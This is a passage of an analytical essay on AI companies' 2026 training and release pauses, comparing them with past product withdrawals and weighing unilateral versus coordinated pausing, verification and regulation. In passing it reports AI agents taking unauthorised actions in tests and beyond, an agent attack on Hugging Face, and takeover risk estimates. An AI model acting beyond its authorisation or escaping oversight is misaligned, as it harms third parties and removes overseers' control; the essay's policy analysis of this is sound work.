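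According to the essay passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the six-week pretraining pause was not a response to a safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had happened. All the other training pauses had followed an incident or an alarming test result.

Anthropic was under pressure, though. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions rumours that the company had found a way to defeat encryption.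 Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were probably exaggerated.

This makes the pretraining delay hard to place on the scale. The protesters wanted far more than six weeks, and no official is known to have asked for a delay. If only a close and specific demand counts as expected pressure, the delay belongs at degree 5. But degree 4 is also reasonable, because the criticism was loud and the company had just sold shares to the public and had a reputation to protect. The release pause fits degree 4 more clearly, because the government had already blocked two of Anthropic's models that year and could do so again if a new one proved easy to misuse.

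### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Reuters, as quoted by Parekh, reported that they were up about 8 percent in early trading, at $98.85. They closed at $106.45, up $14.57 or 15.9 percent, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Both reports are consistent with a close of about $91.90 on the previous trading day. A week earlier, the shares had briefly traded below $83, the price at which the company first sold them.

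Merck's shares, by contrast, fell sharply when it withdrew Vioxx, but Merck was giving up a core product and could expect many more lawsuits. Anthropic's delay affected no current sales and gave no sign that anyone had grounds to sue. Investors may even have thought better security made another government ban less likely.

The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution. It is one company's result on one day, and the 15.9 percent is not adjusted for the wider market. Newly listed shares also tend to swing widely in price. Investors were also weighing the encryption rumours, and some may have bought shares because they took the rumours as a sign of how capable Anthropic's models were. The only safe conclusion is that announcing the delay did not cause a large fall.

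### The halts compared

| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length and ending | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | The new version | ChatGPT, using the previous version | Users' complaints | Reversal began after three days | 3 |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | Open-ended chat for under-18s | Chat for adults, other features for minors | Lawsuits | Intended to be lasting | 3 |
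| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All access to both | Anthropic's other models | Government order | Mythos 5 returned after two weeks, for selected users | 1 |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run | Smaller runs, sales | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | 4 |
| Astra, August 2026 | Part of its training and testing | Work that met the new security rules | Tests of its cyber abilities | Release began about four weeks later | 4 |
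| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, some cyber tests | Other training, sales | Unauthorised actions in tests | Several weeks, but longer for some environments | 4 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Sales | Another unauthorised action | 28 to 33 days, ended after tighter controls | 4 |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Start of pretraining | Smaller-scale research, sales | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks | 4 or 5 |
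| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | General release | Sales of existing models | Inadequate misuse filters | Until the filters improve | 4 |

### What outsiders could check

Customers could see for themselves that ChatGPT had become less flattering and that two Anthropic models had become unavailable overnight. Character.AI's change is harder to check because it depends on how well the company can tell who is under 18.

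Training takes place in private data centres, so outsiders usually learn of a pause only if the company announces it. Even then, they may not learn the dates. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer journalists who asked when its first slowdown had begun. The second pause is easier to date because OpenAI announced it while it was under way and later announced its end, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

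Anthropic's summer pause shows how little outsiders may know about when a company stops work. On 19 August Axios reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training. The pause followed incidents disclosed in July and lasted several weeks, so it was probably still under way, or had only just ended, when the company took that position. Anthropic may have meant that it needed no *further* pause, but customers and officials could easily have concluded that it had never paused anything.

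Both companies asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the incidents, and OpenAI also asked Redwood Research, another research group. Such reviews can establish what the models did, but that doesn't verify how long training stopped. Outsiders can sometimes detect incidents without the company's help. The research firm Transluce AI found signs that an OpenAI agent might have acted without authorisation elsewhere on 19 and 20 September. An agent that reaches someone else's computers may leave traces there, but a paused training run leaves nothing for outsiders to find.

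Anthropic has not published the original schedule against which the delay announced in November is measured. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one group of models and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Suppose a company planned to start pretraining on 15 November and postpones it to 1 January for safety reasons. If the computers it needed would not have been free until 20 December, the decision delays pretraining by 12 days, not 47.

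People with inside access could check whether the delay was real and how long it lasted, using the original schedule and records of how Anthropic used its computers. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees. METR had also examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff earlier in the autumn. Another commenter expected an employee to speak out if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. That is plausible if Anthropic secretly trained the model anyway, but less likely if it only described a convenient gap in its schedule as a safety measure.

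Outsiders can verify the release pause, because everyone would notice a new frontier model on general sale. They cannot easily judge whether the filters have improved enough to justify ending the pause. They could test the filters once the model was on sale, but by then so could people who wanted to misuse it.

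## Whether an AI company would stop before it was forced to

OpenAI and Anthropic have both halted parts of their research without an official order, but neither has given up its place among the leading AI companies. People who follow the industry disagree about whether any company would do that voluntarily, and about whether it should, since its rivals might carry on.

### Promises to stop and their exceptions

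Someone who knew only the history of dangerous products could have predicted most of the AI halts of 2026. Ethyl stopped selling its lead additive for 13 months and Bayer changed only its garden weedkiller, so both kept their main business. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise stopped some of their training for a few weeks and kept selling their existing models.

The companies' written promises to stop have also become weaker. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, it made a narrower promise. If Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or no longer has a lead.

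Under this policy, a company with a three-month lead might have to wait three months, and a company with no lead would not have to wait at all. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical essay on the discussion site LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it most needs one. If so, the policy would require a shorter delay than the six weeks Anthropic announced in November.

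OpenAI made a similar exception when it rewrote its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Both policies let the company relax part of its commitment if a competitor is less careful.

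Defenders of Anthropic's change argue that the old policy could have forced the company to stop on very weak evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against people using its models to make weapons, because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that halts its work in this position may seem to be raising a false alarm, and people may ignore its next warning. Anthropic had also always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

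That is a reasonable objection to a rigid rule, but Merck was in much the same position after its VIGOR trial, and it sold Vioxx for another four and a half years. A company has little reason to look for proof of danger if it may continue until someone finds it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a broader promise that does not depend on what rivals do. In his November essay, he writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not say what evidence would change his mind or who else would judge it. DuPont's promise about CFCs left the same questions open, and the company found the evidence insufficient for 13 years.

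The November delay is the best evidence that an AI company can act without being forced to, because by Amodei's account no incident prompted it. Ethyl, GM and Boeing all stopped only after people had died. The delay contradicts the prediction that companies wait for an incident, but it is consistent with the prediction that their halts are short and partial, because it affected only one stage of work on one model.

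### If one company stops and the others continue

Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but he considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits.

He gave his reasons for slowing down in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents might be able to take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

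Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about these dangers from the weak models of the time. Current models are far more informative, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A six-week delay would provide only 6 to 12 percent of that time, so by his reasoning Anthropic cannot gain the time it needs by delaying on its own.

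In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about the delay, Roger Dearnaley uses a numerical example to illustrate the case against one company stopping alone. He supposes that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic would otherwise win the race, stopping would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

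This assumes that nobody else reacts. Suppose instead that other companies and governments might respond with a joint slowdown, which would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. Stopping is then the better choice if the chance of such a response is above 57 percent. If Anthropic has only an even chance of winning the race anyway, continuing gives a 70 percent chance of a good outcome, and stopping is better if the chance of a joint slowdown is above 29 percent. (The 95 percent and the even chance are invented.)

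The calculation depends heavily on the company's belief that it is safer than its rivals. If OpenAI's managers think AI has an 80 percent chance of going well in their hands and a 60 percent chance in Anthropic's, then by the same calculation they should continue too, and both companies race because each trusts itself more than the other.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He was replying to the writer Scott Alexander, who had coined the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and argued against it as a strategy. According to Buterin, Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the most safety-minded companies get as far ahead as they can, pause just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin says this amounts to the same thing as the cruder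 argument that the good side must win the race. He thinks people should act in ways that would still turn out well if everyone acted that way.

According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander thinks a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, so people should avoid steps that would leave the race to the least careful companies. Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI, accepts that a worldwide pause is unlikely, but he expects moderate forms of stopping and raising the alarm to help even if the race continues.

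Many advocates of a pause do not ask anyone to stop alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt together. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes him as saying that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at protests for a pause, wants company leaders to agree to stop if the others do, and then the United States and China to make the same agreement.

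### A pause that ends if nobody follows

A company could also stop for a limited time. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company halt its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if other developers do not follow. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors.

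If a pause failed to bring about a joint slowdown, the company would lose some of its lead but could keep competing. If that lowered Anthropic's chance of winning from 50 to 40 percent, the chance of a good outcome in the earlier example would fall only from 70 to 68 percent. The pause is therefore worth trying if the chance of a joint slowdown is above about 7 percent, compared with 29 percent for a permanent halt. The example leaves out the possibility that a failed pause makes the next one less convincing.

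Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, also questions whether it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do. Such a promise requires managers to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors are doing and would do, and Irving thinks companies rarely act on such evidence. The histories of Vioxx and the GM ignition switch support him. Merck and GM both found reasons to wait while the evidence was ambiguous, even though it concerned their own products.

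Amodei's theory of how safety practices spread, which he calls a "race to the top", gives some support to the idea that others would follow. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that Anthropic's efforts to stay ahead speed up the whole field.

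A competitor can adopt a new testing method without falling behind, and may attract better staff by doing so. But when one company halts, a competitor that keeps going gains time. So the race to the top probably spreads safeguards much better than it spreads pauses.

### What would convince governments and rivals

The fictional news report of April 2026 challenges the idea that it is futile for a company to stop alone. In the story, Anthropic stops training new models with no date for resuming, and analysts think it has lost at least $150 billion in value. Five countries quickly issue a joint statement. The author argued that such an expensive decision would make governments and rivals take the danger seriously, even if it did not guarantee a treaty.

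Several readers found the reaction implausible because the company in the story offers almost no evidence, saying only that its safety techniques are "not yet adequate". One reader objected that if reporters have to ask why the company stopped, the pause has already failed. To persuade other developers, Anthropic would have to publish something specific that frightened their specialists too.

Another reader suggested a more believable sequence. A company with a two-month lead finds that its best model is dangerous and spends weeks trying cheap fixes, because each day of delay costs it perhaps $2 billion in value. When the fixes fail, it shows its results to government testers and competitors, then asks Congress to make every company pause. The story's author agreed that the fictional pause needed a better explanation and that governments would probably take longer to respond.

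In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding ways to break into computers. The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. In an essay that June, Amodei wrote that many policymakers had become more open to acting, and that other AI companies were starting to accept positions Anthropic had held for years.

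The Mythos case is encouraging but may not apply to a halt in training. Security experts could check the flaws the model found, and software companies could repair them. It is much harder to demonstrate that a model might escape human control before it has done so. The evidence may also be dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how an AI model acquired a dangerous ability could help others reproduce it, whereas Merck's trial results did not help anyone make a more harmful painkiller.

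The company could show such evidence privately to governments and competitors' safety staff. That would protect the details, but the public would again have to take the company's word for the danger. When Anthropic announced the November delay, it said it was raising its own standards and did not report a new danger. An announcement like that sets an example for competitors but gives them no new reason to think their own models are unsafe.

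### How much time Anthropic's measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Eli Lifland, the article's author, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The forecasters run the model with and without a measure, and compare the dates at which AI reaches certain abilities. Because the inputs are very uncertain, the forecasters report the median of a wide range of results.

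A six-week delay to pretraining can set Anthropic back by only a few days because its other research continues. Staff can keep improving training methods and existing models while they wait. The new model can benefit from that work, so it may need less time to reach the same ability once pretraining starts. A halt to all research would presumably delay progress by much more.

Another of Anthropic's measures, the 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, does better in the model. If Anthropic kept to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait applies to each new frontier model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once.

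Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers even this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure for Amodei's offer.

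His figure of 84 days is generous to Anthropic by his own account, because he assumes that nothing useful happens during each wait. It is about three times Lifland's four weeks, though the two figures have different endpoints.

Häggström's main objection is moral. Amodei wants the law to impose longer waits on everyone but won't adopt them alone. Häggström replies that someone on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. This is convincing only if the company's waiting would delay the disaster. It would not if a competitor reached the same point on the same day, though the company might still refuse to take part.

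Supporters of Anthropic reply that the number of days is the wrong measure. Dearnaley points to the researchers the company is moving to safety work. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that they come from teams working on reinforcement learning, pretraining and running the models. Their absence could slow progress in ways that the estimate of two to three days does not include. Better protection against theft could also matter a great deal, even if Anthropic's next model arrived on time, because a thief would not have to follow the company's safety rules.

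Lifland also sees some value in practising a waiting period before a law requires one. That seems right, but Anthropic would have to show what it learned, such as how it separated permitted safety research from forbidden work on capabilities. The AI Futures Project would go much further and have companies pause capabilities research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

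### Rules for every company

*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal from 2023, suggested that developers stop together. A company whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause the relevant work and notify other developers, who would pause similar work too. They would resume once they had suitable safeguards. In the simplest version, only public pressure would make them comply.

In a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that it had 1,224 signatories and points out that it asked for the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. That made the letter easier to sign, but also easier for employers to welcome without changing anything.

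Amodei's September plan also relied on coordination. He wrote that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. In November he proposed a federal law with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
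- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, after a defined administrative process.

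The last part would give the decision to stop to someone outside the company, which DuPont's and Amodei's promises don't do. The AI Futures Project supports the power to block training but expects officials and companies to argue over every case, because nobody can yet measure these risks reliably. It would prefer to limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published soon after the employees' statement, described several ways of doing this. Companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their computing to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. In a full pause, they would have to use all of it to serve customers. Auditors could check such limits without deciding how dangerous a model was, and companies could keep earning money.

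The same article considers a direct limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance per month that a company's AI causes an existential catastrophe. In its example, that limit would reduce the total chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent. The FAA allows a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic aircraft failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times as high, and for a much worse outcome. AI Futures Project acknowledges how high this is, but thinks even 1 percent a month may be extremely hard to achieve.

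Companies also influence the rules that bind them, as DuPont did with CFCs. In October, a draft AI bill from Anthropic leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, a bill on which it was based. He was not sure it was better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. By contrast, in passages from his November essay quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

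### What governments can do now

At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026).

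Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of Trump's AI framework as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits may still make dangers harder to hide, and the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

In June, the US government used export controls against Anthropic, showing that it could remove a finished model from the market almost overnight. Its ability to stop a training run is less certain. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation. But a reader commenting on the project's blog points out that no American statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or limits on computing for AI research.

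The comment covers two older laws that the government might try to use. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict some transactions in an emergency, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs, which suggests that the judges would read it narrowly. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct scarce resources towards national defence. Nobody has used either law to slow down a technology. A company ordered to slow down under either one could therefore challenge the order in court with some hope of success.

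The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model if necessary. This power is much closer to ordinary product-safety law, but it applies to models on the European market, so it would not clearly allow the Commission to stop an American company from training a model it had not yet offered to Europeans.

For now, an order to stop selling an AI model is much more plausible than an order to stop building one, so a company deciding whether to pause training has less reason to fear an order than a carmaker with a known defect does.

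### How a training run differs from a product

A training run is easier to stop than a product is to withdraw, because it has no buyers. The company does not have to take anything back, pay refunds or warn past customers that it may have hurt them. Without the cost of a recall, the company in the earlier example would do better to stop if it expected to pay for more than 50 percent of the harm, down from 55 percent with a recall.

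But an AI company may expect to pay for much less than that. The harm can fall on people who never bought anything from it, as the attack on Hugging Face did. They may not even know which company's model harmed them. The damage could also exceed everything the company owns. If its agents did $500 billion of damage and it had $150 billion, it could pay for at most 30 percent. (These figures are invented, but Amodei's warning was of damage on that scale.)

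Liability would be even less useful after a catastrophe that left no working courts. Mowshowitz calls it a vital tool that is not enough on its own, and Amodei wants regulation as well as lawsuits. The prospect of paying damages therefore gives a company less reason to stop a dangerous training run than to withdraw a dangerous car.

The worst outcomes would also harm the people making the decision. AI executives would not survive human extinction, whereas tobacco executives could expect to live comfortably while their customers fell ill. This should make AI managers more careful than the decision rule predicts, if they believe that the danger is real and that stopping would reduce it. Managers who think a competitor will build the same thing anyway may conclude that they are safer controlling it themselves.

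Most of the evidence about a training run is inside the company. Its staff can therefore discover a danger and halt the run before the model has hurt anyone, but the company can also ignore the danger more easily. Peloton's customers could report accidents to the CPSC, whereas an unreleased model has no customers to report problems. Independent evaluators inside the company would help considerably, especially if they could report to a government with the power to act.

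Delay also has different consequences for an AI company than it had for Merck or Samsung. During a short pause, the company can keep selling its existing models and use the computers freed from training to serve more customers. It can usually resume a training run from a saved copy, whereas sales of a drug may never recover once patients become afraid of it. These advantages probably explain why AI companies have been willing to pause for a few weeks.

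A long halt would be much harder. Samsung could give up the Note 7 and compete again with its next phone, but an AI company that stopped for a year might find its rivals already using their models to build better ones. If AI speeds up AI research, the company may keep falling further behind even after it resumes. It would also have little to sell once customers moved to newer models.

An AI company's rivals would be developing systems with much the same dangers, which puts it in DuPont's position rather than Boeing's. The longer the halt, the more the company needs its rivals to stop too.
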